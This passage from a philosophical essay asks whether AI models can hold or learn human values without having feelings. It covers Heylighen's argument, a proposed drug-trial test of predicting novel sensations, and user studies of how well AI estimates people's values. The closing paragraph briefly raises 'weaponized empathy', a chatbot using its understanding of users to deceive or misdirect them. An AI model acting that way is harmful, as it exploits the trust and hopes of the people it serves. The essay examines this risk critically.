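Heylighen's argument is therefore mainly about whether a model can hold a value as its own. One reply is that where a value came from doesn't settle whether someone holds it now. A woman who first went to football matches to please her husband may, ten years later, care about the team more than he does. Heylighen could answer that she acquired this passion with the help of feelings that evolution gave her. But if a freak accident produced an exact copy of the patient in the opening example, the copy would presumably hate vertigo as much as the patient does, although natural selection played no part in making her.

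The copy does have a living body that can come to harm, and Heylighen's argument is more convincing if it is about that body rather than about history. He thinks nothing is at stake for a model because it has no life for events to help or threaten. He says that even when a prompt seems to upset a model, nothing inside the model has changed, and the only trace is in the text of the conversation. Berg and Kaiser's experiments with valence vectors are some evidence against this, since a state that left no trace in the text still affected a model's later choices. But that state lasted no longer than the stored record of the conversation, and nobody knows whether it mattered to the model.

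It is also unclear why only something that has to keep itself alive could value anything. People value music and distant galaxies, and some give their lives for a cause. Heylighen can say that these values developed late from mechanisms for survival, but this again explains where they came from, not what it is to hold them. Functionalists would say that a system with the right pattern of choices, emotions and reasoning holds a value, whatever produced that pattern.

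### Experiences nobody has reported

A learner that cannot feel would be most likely to make mistakes where there are no reports to learn from. Suppose a new drug for the patient's illness causes a sensation that no earlier drug has caused. The first volunteer to take it may know within an hour whether she would take it again. A learner that relies on reports has to extrapolate from similar drugs or wait for her to say how it felt.

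Extrapolation works well if the new experience is similar to familiar ones. If a drug disturbs the inner ear, a model can guess that it will make people dizzy and that they will dislike it. Less familiar experiences will probably be harder to predict. Language models had more trouble, for instance, with blends of smells that hardly anyone had described.

Preferences about a new sense would be even harder to predict. If an implant let people feel the direction of magnetic north as a sensation unlike any they have had, they might love it, stop noticing it after a week, or want it removed. A model could only guess which, as could anyone without the implant. A person with the implant has an advantage over the model because she has tried it. Testing whether the capacity to feel is an advantage in itself would therefore require comparing the model with people who have not tried the implant either.

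People have one clear advantage over a model without feelings because they can try the implant. The advantage shrinks once the first users have described the sensation, since anyone can learn from their descriptions. In Gilbert's experiments, people made better predictions from a single stranger's report than from their own imaginations. But someone who has felt the sensation still has to report that it is pleasant, however well the model can use that report.

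Researchers could use a drug trial to test whether never having felt anything makes a learner worse at predicting new experiences. Before anyone took the drug, the researchers would give a model and a group of people the same facts about how it acts in the body. Both would predict how volunteers would rate the sensation it caused, what they would compare it to, and what they would give up to avoid it. If the people predicted better, the most likely explanation would be that they had imagined the sensation by drawing on similar ones they remembered. That would be good evidence for premise 4, even if learning a preference means only predicting it. If the people and the model did equally well, and both beat a simple guess based on the average side effect, the people's experience would seem to have given them little advantage.

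Predicting the ratings would not be enough to show understanding. For that, the researchers could release a few volunteers' reports and ask about situations that the reports don't cover:

- whether a week of the sensation would be worse than seven separate days of it
- whether a pilot would mind it more than an office worker
- whether people would still refuse the drug if it worked twice as well

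A learner that understood why the volunteers disliked the sensation should get most of these right and identify which of its answers were doubtful. It should also apply that understanding unprompted, for example by warning a pilot who asked only about the dose. Blind people passed a similar test when they reasoned about the colours of objects from an imaginary island.

### What users conclude

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people exchange messages with a chatbot called Day for a month, then interviewed each of them for two hours about what an AI had inferred from the messages. The participants looked at a map of the topics they had discussed. They rated answers that AI personas had given on their behalf, without knowing which persona was which. Finally, they compared the AI's estimate of their values with their own answers to a 57-item questionnaire. By the end, 13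 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants distinguished sharply between understanding values and having them. The paper compares the AI to a thermometer, which shows how warm it is without feeling warm.

The AI's estimates were fairly good. They correlated at about 0.58 with the participants' own scores for each value, and 63.6% were within one point of the participant's answer. On questions tailored to each participant, the persona based on their messages matched their answers 77% of the time, compared with 25% for a persona with the opposite values. But the AI tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

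The participants' conviction is weak evidence that the AI understood them. Five preferred its portrait of their values to the one based on their own answers, in some cases with good reason. One realised she had misread some of the questions, and another said she always picked an answer near the middle. But others found the AI's explanations so persuasive that they immediately changed their minds about themselves. If an explanation can change what a person believes about her own values, her agreement with it doesn't show that it was right. The study also concerned broad values, such as tradition, which depend much less on sensation than a preference for nausea over vertigo does.

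The participants' distinction matters even if a model understands them very well, because a system that knows what someone values can use this knowledge to help her or to manipulate her. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding to deceive or misdirect people. A lack of concern for the user would make this more likely, but being able to feel would not rule it out, since con men have feelings and still exploit what their victims hope for.
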